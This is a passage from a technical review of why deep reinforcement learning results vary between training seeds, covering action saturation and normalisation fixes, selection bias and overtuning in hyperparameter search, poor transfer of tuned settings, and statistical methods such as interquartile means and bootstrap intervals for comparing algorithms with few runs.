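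- **Poor early image processing.** They gave new agents the image-processing layers of a successful run, and the average standard deviation over the five tasks hardly moved, from 181 to 174.
- **Evaluation noise.** On the walking task, the variance between runs was about 40 times the variance between one agent's episodes. On the noisiest task, testing each agent on 100 episodes instead of 10 would have cut the standard deviation by less than a fifth.

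### Saturated actions

In all the failed runs, the policy's actions were stuck near their limits. DrQ-v2's policy network computes a number $u$ for each joint and passes it through $\tanh$, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. Training adjusts the policy through the slope of this function, $1 - \tanh^2(u)$, which is 0.79 at $u = 0.5$, 0.01 at $u = 3$ and 0.0002 at $u = 5$. When $u$ is far from 0, the gradient almost vanishes and the network barely changes.

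In the failed walking runs, the average size of the actions stayed close to 1 throughout training. Every run seemed to start in this state, and most escaped it. The failed agents had enough information but didn't learn from it. They received some reward from the beginning, and they kept trying different actions because DrQ-v2 adds its exploratory noise after the $\tanh$.

The most effective repair was penultimate normalisation. Let $\Lambda(s)$ be the list of outputs from the network's second-to-last layer. The usual network multiplies it by a matrix of weights $L$ to get $u$, so $u$ grows without limit as $\Lambda(s)$ grows. The normalised network first divides the list by its length:

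$$u = L\,\frac{\Lambda(s)}{\lVert \Lambda(s) \rVert}$$

Now $u$ depends only on the direction of $\Lambda(s)$, and no component can exceed the length of the corresponding row of $L$. The table shows results for this and other repairs, averaged over the five tasks, with ten runs per task for each repair.

| Change to DrQ-v2 | Average score | Average standard deviation | Standard deviation on walking |
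|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 181 | 350 |
| Penultimate normalisation, policy network | 478 | 84 | 8 |
| Penultimate normalisation, policy and critic | 568 | 92 | 7 |
| Penalty on large values of $u$ | 468 | 100 | 15 |
| Layer normalisation | 507 | 142 | 14 |
| Limit on the size of gradients | 351 | 188 | 425 |

Fixes for oversized signals nearly eliminated the spread on the walking task, but limiting the gradients did not. This supports the diagnosis better than inspecting failed runs alone. Normalising the critic also helped, probably because its value estimates otherwise varied widely early in training.

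Bjorck and colleagues then combined normalisation in both networks, the penalty, and some extra early training for the image-processing layers. Across 21 tasks, 16 of which were not used in the design, the average standard deviation fell by more than half. Scores mostly rose, but they fell on two tasks.

Four of the five tasks with the widest remaining spread had sparse rewards, meaning that most actions earn nothing. On these tasks, Bjorck and colleagues found a different fault. DrQ-v2 trains two critics and uses the lower estimate as its target, to counter overestimation. If one critic outputs zero everywhere and rewards are nearly always zero, the target is also zero, and the other critic learns to output zero. Bjorck and colleagues averaged the two estimates when training the critics and extended the extra training of the image layers to the whole run, which cut the standard deviation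 on the pendulum from 284 to 24. With these changes, the average standard deviation over the 21 tasks was less than a third of the original.

That figure is for one agent on one collection of tasks, and Bjorck and colleagues used seven of the 21 tasks to choose the repairs. They expect other agents to need different repairs.

### The same repair in PPO and SAC

Tanaka and Mahmood tested this by adding layer normalisation, penultimate normalisation or both to PPO and SAC, with 100 runs per task. They kept the default hyperparameters. For each task they calculated two ratios:

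$$\text{spread ratio} = \frac{\text{90\% range with the change}}{\text{90\% range without it}} \qquad \text{median ratio} = \frac{\text{median score without the change}}{\text{median score with it}}$$

A change is clearly good when both ratios are below 1, so that runs are more alike and the typical run scores higher.

The spread ratio can mislead when used alone. In a different experiment by Bjorck and colleagues, on the walking task, the combined repairs cut the standard deviation from 350 to 6 and raised the average from 769 to 964. Multiplying the original agent's learning rate by ten cut the standard deviation to 4, but only because every run failed, and the average fell to 27. Using standard deviations and averages instead of 90% ranges and medians, the spread ratios are 0.02 for the repairs and 0.01 for the higher learning rate, which favours the agent that failed. The score ratios,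 where lower is better, are 0.8 and 29.

Improving an algorithm can also increase the spread between runs. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses a language model to evolve reinforcement-learning algorithms and tests them on tasks including MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The baseline scored −200, the worst possible score, in all ten runs. The evolved algorithm solved the task in eight runs and scored −200 in the other two, so the standard deviation rose from zero to about 31.

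For PPO, normalisation generally either narrowed the spread without lowering the median much or raised the median. On a task in which a robotic finger spins an object, the two kinds of normalisation together brought the runs visibly closer. For SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or widened, so normalisation does not reduce it for every algorithm. These results are stronger evidence than most of the figures from Bjorck and colleagues because they use one hundred runs per task rather than ten.

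Tanaka and Mahmood did not test why the two algorithms responded differently. One plausible reason is that SAC's bonus for varied actions discourages a policy from settling at the limits of the action range. Bjorck and colleagues discuss earlier work in which SAC's actions saturated once researchers removed that bonus. Another plausible reason is that the PPO networks used $\tanh$ in their hidden layers, whereas SAC's used ReLU, which does not level off for large positive inputs. *Hadamard Representation* (2024) reports that saturated $\tanh$ units stop learning and distort the layers after them. If saturation is the main fault that normalisation repairs, SAC had less to gain. Different learning rates might change the result, since the defaults suit networks without normalisation.

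### Training runs to act alike

Newer work aims at consistency directly. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure how differently separately trained agents act, since two agents with the same score may still fail in different situations. Their method starts from policies that choose each action with probability

$$\pi(a|s) \propto \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

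where the temperature $\alpha$ sets how random the choice is. Suppose one run values two actions at 10 and 9, and another values them at 9 and 10. At a temperature of 0.1, each agent picks its favourite more than 99.99% of the time, so the two almost always act differently. At a temperature of 2, each picks its favourite only 62% of the time, and the policies are much closer. Hussing and colleagues prove that if both runs set the temperature to at least their largest disagreement about any action's value in that state, divided by a constant $c$, the KL divergence between their policies is at most $2c$.

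A run has no access to the values learned in other runs, so the practical method, QED (Q-value expectile disagreement), instead uses the disagreement between two critics trained within the same run. It keeps the temperature high while the critics disagree and lowers it as they converge. Across 18 control tasks, QED reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude and the variance of their returns by about 50%, but the agents needed somewhat more experience to learn. Halving the variance lowers the standard deviation by only about 29%, so agents can act much more alike while their scores still differ considerably.

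Agents can behave consistently and still perform badly, just as a narrow spread in scores can occur when all the scores are low. Agents that all ignored their observations and acted in one fixed way would be perfectly consistent but useless, so Hussing and colleagues pair the measure of consistency with the return.

### Tasks where exploration decides

Checking whether a failed run ever received a reward helps to distinguish bad luck in exploration from a faulty design. The failed agents on the walking task received rewards, so the fault lay in learning. The same is probably true of the failed pendulum runs that Irpan reported, because the reward in that task rises steadily as the pendulum nears the vertical.

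The Control Suite's pendulum, on which 30% of Tanaka and Mahmood's PPO runs failed, is harder to classify. Bjorck and colleagues count it among the sparse tasks, so those runs may never have found the reward. But on the same task, averaging the critics' estimates and also training the image layers for longer removed most of DrQ-v2's spread, which neither change did alone. We therefore can't conclude that exploration is at fault just because a task's reward is sparse.

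A small state space doesn't guarantee consistent results between runs when rewards are sparse. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents learned to reach goals on an 8×8 grid. With identical settings, success in testing ranged from about 26% to 67% across seeds, although the runs looked similar during training.

In tasks like DeepSea, exploration better explains the spread between runs, because a run may never find the treasure. Normalisation can't help an agent that has never seen a reward, because the agent has nothing to learn from. Larger tasks often have longer paths to the reward, so as tasks grow, fixes to the network, such as normalisation, can probably remove a smaller share of the spread, and better exploration or more training matters more. None of these experiments tested this by varying the size of the state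 space.

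## Why tuned hyperparameters do worse on new seeds

When results still vary between runs, the hyperparameters that score best on a few tuning seeds often score lower on new ones, even if nobody has made a mistake.

### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Suppose an experimenter compares 20 equally good configurations by training one agent with each. Under every configuration, agents' scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30 between runs. The 20 scores differ only by chance, and the highest is about 156 on average. The experimenter keeps the configuration that produced the highest score and reports that score. Agents trained with the same configuration on new seeds still average 100, because the extra 56 or so points came from chance.

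Statisticians call this selection bias. For $k$ equally good configurations with $n$ seeds each, the winner's average score during tuning is

$$\mu + m_k\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\mu$ is the true average, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $m_k$ is the average of the highest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 draws, $m_k$ is 1.87. The table gives the winner's score for different numbers of configurations and seeds. The true average is 100 throughout.

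| Configurations tried | One seed each | Five seeds each | Ten seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 135 | 116 | 111 |
| 20 | 156 | 125 | 118 |
| 100 | 175 | 134 | 124 |

Selection bias can make one method look better than another that is just as good. If a researcher tunes a new method over 20 configurations with five seeds each and runs an older method once on fresh seeds with its default settings, the new method will seem about 25 points better even if the two are identical.

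Real configurations differ in their true averages. Suppose the true averages of the 20 configurations vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so the best one averages about 119. With one seed each, the configuration with the highest tuning score gets about 159 but truly averages only 106. With five seeds each, it scores 131 and truly averages 111. Noise therefore inflates the reported score and makes the experimenter more likely to pick the wrong configuration.

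### An inflated score or a worse choice

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines separate measures for these two effects in supervised learning, where the goal is a low error. Meta-overfitting is the chosen configuration's true error minus the error it showed during tuning. Overtuning is the chosen configuration's true error minus the lowest true error of any configuration that led the search at some point.

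For example, suppose a search selects three configurations in turn as its best so far, each with a lower tuning error than the last, and their true errors are 20%, 12% and 14%. The search returns the third, so overtuning is 2 percentage points. Stopping at the second would have cut the error by 8 points instead of 6, so overtuning lost a quarter of the possible improvement. If a search chooses among 20 equally good configurations, meta-overfitting is large, but overtuning is zero because every choice has the same true error.

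Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large tuning studies, leaving out searches that barely improved on the first configuration tried. About 60% of the remaining searches had no overtuning. In about 10%, the chosen configuration was worse than the first one.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes experiments, also in supervised learning, in which tuning models directly on the test data inflated their scores on every benchmark. The ranking of the models barely changed as long as all of them had the same advantage. This is less reassuring for reinforcement learning, where scores vary far more between seeds.

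### Tuning scores and test scores in reinforcement learning

The most direct evidence in reinforcement learning comes from Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*. They studied PPO, SAC and DQN on two classic control tasks, two small grid worlds and three simulated robots. They first varied one hyperparameter at a time, with five seeds per value. Almost every hyperparameter mattered. The worst value performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases.

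Average scores changed fairly smoothly as a hyperparameter moved away from its best value, which should make tuning easy, but the results of single seeds were much less regular. Some runs crashed during training, and some seeds of mediocre configurations scored higher than the best seeds of configurations that were better on average.

Eimer and colleagues then compared three automatic tuning methods, random search, DEHB and PB2, giving each a budget of ten full training runs. DEHB gives many configurations short training runs, continues with the promising ones and combines good configurations into new ones. PB2 trains several agents in parallel, periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best, and adjusts their hyperparameters during training.

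They tuned PPO on Acrobot, in which a two-jointed arm must swing its tip above a line, and SAC on a pendulum task. For each method, they compared the selected hyperparameters' score on the tuning seeds with their score on new test seeds. The scores are negated rewards, so lower is better.

| Task and tuning seeds | DEHB, tuning | DEHB, test | PB2, tuning | PB2, test | Random search, tuning | Random search, test |
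|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, 1 | 71 | 341 | 305 | 354 | 78 | 137 |
| Acrobot, 3 | 76 | 381 | 301 | 411 | 88 | 99 |
| Acrobot, 5 | 79 | 465 | 229 | 472 | 89 | 117 |
| Acrobot, 10 | 156 | 465 | 405 | 474 | 108 | 100 |
| Pendulum, 1 | 112 | 151 | 78 | 841 | 89 | 168 |
| Pendulum, 3 | 125 | 145 | 133 | 171 | 151 | 159 |
| Pendulum, 5 | 127 | 350 | 134 | 661 | 135 | 398 |
| Pendulum, 10 | 742 | 319 | 282 | 469 | 145 | 150 |

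The test score was worse than the tuning score in 22 of the 24 comparisons. The number of test seeds is five in the paper's text but ten in the table's caption.

Random search on Acrobot followed much the same pattern as the worked example. With one tuning seed, the score worsened from 78 on that seed to 137 on test seeds, while with three it worsened only from 88 to 99.

Selection bias is unlikely to explain all of DEHB's results on Acrobot. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, and the agent loses one point per step until the arm reaches the line, so an average loss of 465 points means that the agents almost always failed. A configuration with that average can lose as few as 79 points in at most about one run in twelve. The chance of five such runs in a row is at most about one in 250,000, so a search this small would be very unlikely to find them. Eimer and colleagues attribute the gaps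 to overfitting to the tuning seeds, but something else probably differed between tuning and testing here. Training length may have differed, because DEHB scores many configurations on short runs and an agent that does well early can collapse later.

### Why more tuning seeds did not simply help

In the worked example, adding seeds always helps because the number of configurations stays at 20. With a fixed budget, each run that repeats a configuration leaves one fewer run for testing a new one. An experimenter with ten runs can try ten configurations once each or two configurations five times each, but the second option leaves very few configurations to choose from.

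Averaging over seeds also makes good configurations harder to find, because one failed seed can spoil the average of a configuration that usually works. When Eimer and colleagues tuned with ten seeds, the tuning scores were mostly worse. Part of that drop only reflects that averages over more seeds are less inflated by luck. But the test scores often got worse too, and Eimer and colleagues conclude that using many seeds makes the search substantially harder.

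Some of the worsening may be chance. On the pendulum, random search's test score worsened from 159 with three tuning seeds to 398 with five, but the standard deviation across the repeated searches was 486. Four searches that ended with a score of about 155 and one that ended with about 1,370 would give these figures. One very bad search in five would be weak evidence that five tuning seeds are worse than three.

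### Larger searches on simulated robots

Eimer and colleagues also ran larger searches, of 16 and 64 runs, on three robots in the Brax physics simulator and three games in Procgen, which generates new levels automatically. They tuned on seeds 0 to 4 and tested on seeds 5 to 14. The table gives the robot results for PPO with 64 runs, averaged over three searches, where higher is better.

| | Published settings | DEHB, tuning | DEHB, test | Random search, tuning | Random search, test |
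|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,448 | 7,170 | 4,696 | 6,344 | 669 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,904 | 8,202 | 8,039 | 7,891 | 950 |
| Humanoid | 3,235 | 4,338 | 5,205 | 2,932 | 325 |

DEHB's configurations beat the published settings on test seeds for all three robots, even though its tuning score for Ant was inflated. The advantage on Humanoid is uncertain because the standard deviation across searches was 2,781. Random search scored nearly as well as DEHB on Ant and HalfCheetah during tuning, then did very badly on test seeds. With only 16 runs, random search had reached 5,165 on Ant's test seeds, which was better than the larger search achieved. Trying more configurations makes it more likely that a lucky score decides the winner, although with three searches per method, one or two bad choices could account for much of random search's poor test results.

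Eimer and colleagues recommend tuning on one set of at least five seeds, reporting results on another, listing the seeds in both sets, and giving every method in a comparison the same tuning budget. Some recent work follows this advice. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes searches of 200 trials whose seed numbers start at 100,000, so that they can't overlap with the seeds used for the final results.

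### More configurations or more seeds

Whether to use a budget of runs for more configurations or more seeds per configuration depends on how much the configurations differ. The table extends the worked example to a budget of 100 runs, still with a standard deviation of 30 between runs. Each entry is the true average of the winning configuration.

| Standard deviation between configurations' true averages | 100 configurations, one seed | 20 configurations, five seeds | 10 configurations, ten seeds |
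|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108 | 111 | 111 |
| 30 | 153 | 151 | 144 |
| 60 | 235 | 209 | 191 |

Repeating runs is worthwhile when configurations differ little, because a single score is then mostly noise. If they differ a lot, one run is enough to recognise a good configuration, so it is better to try as many as possible. A wide search at the start of a project usually resembles the bottom row, while the final adjustments to a working agent resemble the top row.

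Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (*Quantity vs. Quality*, 2020) tested this choice with PPO on two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. Each search could train 100 agents. They retrained each search's winner with 20 seeds and repeated the whole search 40 times for the cart and 15 times for the pendulum. On the cart, the winners of random search averaged 139 with one run per configuration, 123 with three and 106 with five. The search covered every discount factor from 0 to 1, so the configurations probably differed enormously, as in the bottom row. On the pendulum, repeating runs made no clear difference once the search had used all 100 agents.

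The best method on both tasks was a form of Bayesian optimisation that allows for noise. It fits a statistical model that predicts a configuration's score from the scores of similar ones, estimates how noisy the scores are, and uses the model to choose what to try next. It also picks the winner by predicted score instead of highest observed score, so a lucky run counts for less if similar configurations did badly. Its winners averaged 158 on the cart, against 149 for the more common version, which can get stuck around a lucky result. Using nearby configurations as extra seeds works only if scores change smoothly with the hyperparameters, which Eimer and colleagues found to be broadly true of average scores.

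### When tuning changes which algorithm wins

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often noisy tuning leads to a wrong conclusion about algorithms. They trained two versions of DQN and two simpler algorithms on six small control tasks, with 48 to 72 hyperparameter configurations per algorithm and 250 runs of every combination, which gave them a reliable ranking. They then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing a few of these runs per configuration, tuning each algorithm on them, and comparing the tuned algorithms. The table gives the share of simulated papers that ranked the algorithms wrongly.

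| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Even with 30 runs per configuration, far more than most papers use, about a fifth of the simulated Acrobot studies produced a wrong ranking. In the supervised result, by contrast, rankings stayed the same. Results from four algorithms on six small tasks can't establish how often published rankings are wrong, but larger tasks, where each run takes more compute, usually get fewer runs.

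Patterson and colleagues propose choosing one configuration per algorithm for all tasks. An experimenter runs every configuration about three times on each task, converts the scores to a common scale, picks the configuration with the best average across tasks, and retrains it in many new runs. This gave the correct overall ranking in all 10,000 simulated cases and took less computation than tuning on each task with ten runs. Averaging across six tasks cancels much of the noise. However, the method only shows which algorithm does best with one setting for every task, and its rankings on individual tasks were less consistent.

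The choice of hyperparameters can also depend on how "best" is defined. For DQN on Cartpole, Patterson and colleagues found that a learning rate of $2^{-10}$ produced the highest-scoring runs, $2^{-9}$ had the highest average score, and $2^{-7}$ had the fewest disastrous runs. Most researchers tune on the average, so they may not pick the most reliable setting.

### Settings that do not carry over to another task

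A tuned configuration can also do worse because the task changes. Its true average may be excellent on the task used for tuning and poor on another. More tuning seeds fix the problem of seed luck but not this one. In a further simulation, Patterson and colleagues tuned each algorithm on two randomly chosen tasks out of the six, with 100 runs per configuration, and tested it on all six. That many runs nearly eliminated seed luck, but the ranking of the algorithms still changed greatly with the choice of tuning tasks. DQN configurations chosen on other tasks were likely to do worse than random actions on Lunar Lander.

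Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied the same problem in about 108,000 runs. They varied 12 hyperparameters for two agents derived from DQN and Rainbow, on 26 Atari games with five seeds each. They trained the agents for 100,000 actions (400,000 frames) and for 40 million frames.

For each hyperparameter, they ranked the values from best to worst in each situation, giving values with overlapping scores a shared rank. They then measured how far each value's rank moved between situations, on a scale from 0 for a value whose rank never changes to 1 for a value that is best in one situation and worst in another. The average over all the values is the hyperparameter's score, and a high score means it probably needs retuning.

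The best settings mostly carried over from one agent to the other, but mostly not from short to long training, even for the same agent and game. The settings that most needed retuning were the number of steps between network updates and a small constant that the Adam optimiser uses mainly to prevent division by zero. Settings carried over least well between games. For example, the ranking of batch sizes (the number of past experiences used in each update) on Kangaroo was nearly the reverse of the ranking on Gopher.

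Part of the difference between games and agents may come from the measure, which uses the gap between a hyperparameter value's best and worst ranks. That gap tends to be wider across 26 games than across two agents. With five seeds, chance will also have changed some ranks, although the shared ranks guard against this. The reversals between particular games are stronger evidence, and they cast doubt on the common practice of tuning on three to five games and reporting results on the full set.

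Hyperparameters tuned for one training length can do worse at another. A model-based agent called SiMPLe beat Rainbow when both had only 100,000 actions to learn from, but Rainbow was using settings chosen for a run hundreds of times longer. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow's hyperparameters for 100,000 actions, changing nothing else, and it beat SiMPLe.

### Measuring how much an algorithm depends on tuning

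Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this dependence into a number. Let $\Gamma(e,h)$ be the average score of configuration $h$ on task $e$, rescaled so that tasks are comparable. The sensitivity of an algorithm over a set of tasks $E$ is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\max_h \Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h)$$

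Sensitivity is the average score with the best configuration for each task minus the average with the best single configuration for all tasks. If configuration X scores 0.9 on one task and 0.3 on another, while Y scores 0.6 and 0.7, tuning for each task gives an average of 0.8. The best single configuration is Y, which averages 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.15.

Adkins and colleagues applied this to PPO in about 4.3 million runs, with 625 configurations, five simulated robots and 200 runs per combination. They compared plain PPO with versions that rescale its observations, its value targets or its advantages, which are estimates of how much better an action was than expected. These versions rescale the data that PPO learns from, whereas the layer normalisation and penultimate normalisation that narrowed the spread between PPO runs rescale signals inside the network. All three versions that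 rescaled advantages raised both the tuned score and sensitivity, and in two of them sensitivity rose by more than the score. No version clearly raised the score while lowering sensitivity. An algorithm can therefore look better in a paper partly because it gains more from tuning, and a user with a new task and a small budget can't fully reproduce that tuning.

A second measure counts how many hyperparameters a user must tune for each task to reach 95% of the score obtained by tuning all of them. Some versions levelled off after three of the study's four hyperparameters were tuned, while others kept improving with every one. Both measures depend on the tasks chosen, and adding easy tasks on which every setting works could make an algorithm look less sensitive.

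### Tuning on a small version of a problem

Researchers often tune on a small or short version of a problem because full-size runs cost too much. Sometimes they can't tune on the full problem at all. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) points out that tuning in a simulator relies on restarting at will and discarding failed trials, which a system that learns in the real world can't do.

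Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well short tuning runs predict long ones. They tuned DQN on the first 100,000 steps of two tasks, then trained the chosen configurations for 10 million steps. Performance on both tasks collapsed after the first 100,000 steps. One task changed at intervals, which could explain the collapse there, but the other, balancing a pole, never changed. This happened whether they chose configurations by average score, by final score or by the worst seed. SAC tuned on 1% of a run at first learned faster than it did with its default settings, but learned almost nothing once the task changed halfway through.

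Short tuning runs favour hyperparameters that learn fast, which may not be the most stable. On the changing task, the best learning rate was 0.001 when tuning used 1% of the run and 0.0001 when it used the whole run. Performance improved when tuning used more of the run, and the share needed depended on the agent and the task.

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, had more success. Instead of carrying over one setting, they worked out how the best setting changes. They trained SAC and two related algorithms on 12 control tasks while varying the number of network updates per step of new experience, here written $u$. The best learning rate followed

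$$\eta^*(u) \approx \left(\frac{\beta}{u}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and the best batch size followed a rule of the same form. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, quadrupling the number of updates would halve the best learning rate. Rules fitted to between one and eight updates per step also gave good settings for one update every two steps, and they did better than keeping the settings tuned for two updates per step. A similar rule predicted the best $u$ for budgets larger than any used to fit it.

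The two results are compatible. Mesbahi and colleagues carried over fixed hyperparameter values, which fail when the best value changes with scale. Rybkin and colleagues tuned at several scales and extrapolated the trend. Their method takes more runs than tuning once, and their study covers only three hyperparameters and fairly small networks of fixed size. They increased the budget of data and computation without enlarging the state space.

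Neither study tests tuning on a small state space and then training on a large one. DeepSea, the grid in which only one sequence of moves leads to the treasure, shows why that could fail even with plenty of tuning seeds. Suppose two configurations both explore at random, but one completes 1,000 episodes and the other 500. If reaching the treasure takes seven correct moves, they find it in more than 99.9% and about 98% of runs, so five seeds of each will usually all succeed and the experimenter can't tell the configurations apart. If it takes ten, the rates fall to 62% and 39%, and the choice of configuration matters much more.

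Experiments on simulated robots support this. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) reports that scores on HalfCheetah depended strongly on the learning rate and discount factor, while scores on simpler tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, were stable over most of the range of settings. An easy version of a task can rule out settings that fail everywhere, but choosing among the rest requires a version hard enough that some runs fail. Tuning at two or three task sizes would also show whether the best settings change as the task grows.

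## What a few training runs can and cannot show

Most studies compare methods using three to ten runs of each. To test how misleading such a comparison can be, Henderson and colleagues compared an algorithm with itself. They trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test averaged over all of training gave $t = -9.09$ and $p = 0.0016$, where $p$ is the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups don't differ.

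Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one split with a striking difference shows that chance can produce such a difference, but not that it often does. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often it happens. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of DDPG on HalfCheetah and tested each pair for a difference at the 5% level. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time. A bootstrap test did so about 10% of the time.

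These rates suggest that Henderson and colleagues' split was unlucky, but a field that makes thousands of comparisons will see many such splits. Twenty independent comparisons at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Henderson and colleagues also found papers that averaged only the best few of several runs, which is worse because it hides failed runs. If 30% of runs fail, the best five of ten will all be successful 95% of the time.

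### Failures that never appear

A few runs can all succeed even if the algorithm sometimes fails. If a fraction $f$ of runs fail, the chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-f)^n$.

| Runs | Chance of seeing no failure if 30% fail | If 10% fail | If 5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 73% | 86% |
| 5 | 17% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 12% | 36% |
| 59 | almost 0% | 0.2% | 5% |

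Tanaka and Mahmood found that PPO failed in 30% of runs on the pendulum. At that rate, it takes nine runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and if only 5% of runs fail, it takes 59. When three out of three runs succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level.

Suppose again that agents score 800 when they learn and 0 when they fail, and that the true average is 560. An experimenter whose three agents all happen to learn will report an average of 800 with a standard error of zero, and cannot detect the overestimate from those three scores.

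Failures also distort comparisons. If two identical methods each fail 30% of the time and each is trained five times, there is about a 30% chance that one has at least two more failures than the other, so that their averages differ by 320 points or more.

### A hundred runs of five Atari algorithms

Researchers often hope that testing on many tasks will make up for having few runs on each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) checked this on Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Researchers rescale each game's scores so that a random agent gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Most earlier studies had trained three or five agents per game, averaged their scores, and reported the median of the 26 averages.

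Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on every game. They then drew small random sets of these runs to see what medians a typical study could have reported. The medians varied widely, and several published medians were far from the expected value. OTR scored higher than DER in the published figures, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better.

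Noise in the game averages also biases the median, because it changes which games land in the middle and the changes don't cancel out. SPR's expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from its median with 100 runs, which is more than a third of its 0.08 lead over a version of DrQ. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a reasonably certain median requires 50 to 100 runs per game, while many researchers had thought 20 or 30 were enough.

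Some of the apparent progress came from changes in scoring. CURL's published score came from a protocol similar to taking the best result during training instead of the final one. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend three tools for studies that can't do more runs. One is the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 26 games and ten runs each, it averages the middle 130 of 260 scores. Detecting the same improvement takes far fewer runs with the interquartile mean than with the median. When they artificially raised one set of SPR scores, reliably detecting a 25% improvement with the median took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100.

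The stratified bootstrap puts a 95% confidence interval around such an average. It randomly resamples each game's runs with replacement, drawing as many as the original experiment had for that game, and recalculates the average. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Agarwal and colleagues checked these intervals against 200 runs of DER and found that they worked well with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three.

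The performance profile plots the whole distribution of scores. For each score $\tau$, it gives the share of runs that did better:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

Here $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on task $m$, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. If 30% of a method's runs score 0 and the rest score 800, the profile stays flat at 0.7 from 0 up to 800, so the failures are easy to see.

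Agarwal and colleagues used these tools to re-examine published results on other benchmarks. On the full Atari benchmark, the intervals for DQN and C51 overlapped substantially, although researchers had considered C51 much better. On six Control Suite tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to beat. On Procgen, the team estimated how likely a run of a newer algorithm was to beat a run of an older one on a randomly chosen game. UCB-DrAC's chance of beating PLR was only 40% to 50%, and for several other pairs the newer algorithm's chance was 50% to 70%.

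A 64% chance that a run of one method outscores a run of another may still reflect a real improvement. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a gain of half a standard deviation produces this chance. But someone who trains one agent with each method and picks the one with the higher score would choose the worse method more than a third of the time.

Researchers disagree on how many runs are enough. *Position* (2024), which argues that benchmarking in reinforcement learning has serious limits, says that trustworthy bootstrap intervals need at least about 100 runs per algorithm and environment. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how scores from different environments are combined, since one of the weighting methods in that paper gave valid intervals with just over ten runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with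 a single task, where there are no other scores to combine. Of several 95% intervals calculated from the same ten DQN runs on a small navigation task, four missed the average of 250 runs. The interval from one method that makes very few assumptions did contain it, but that method's intervals stay extremely wide even with many runs.

### What an average over tasks leaves out

Adding runs narrows the confidence interval around the interquartile mean, but the agents on each task vary as much as before. Tanaka and Mahmood illustrated this by plotting the interval and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile over the scores of 100 PPO runs on single tasks.

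The interquartile mean can also discard the runs that matter. Suppose 20% of runs score zero on every task and the rest score 800. The interquartile mean is 800 because all the failures fall in the discarded bottom quarter, while the ordinary mean is 640. If 30% of runs fail, the interquartile mean is 720 and the ordinary mean is 560. A method whose runs all score 560 has the same ordinary mean, but it ranks lower by interquartile mean than the method that fails in 30% of runs.

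Failures on a single task are even easier to miss. If 30% of runs fail on one Atari game out of 26 and none fail elsewhere, the failures make up about 1% of the pooled scores. A performance profile would show them as a barely visible dip and would not show which game they came from.

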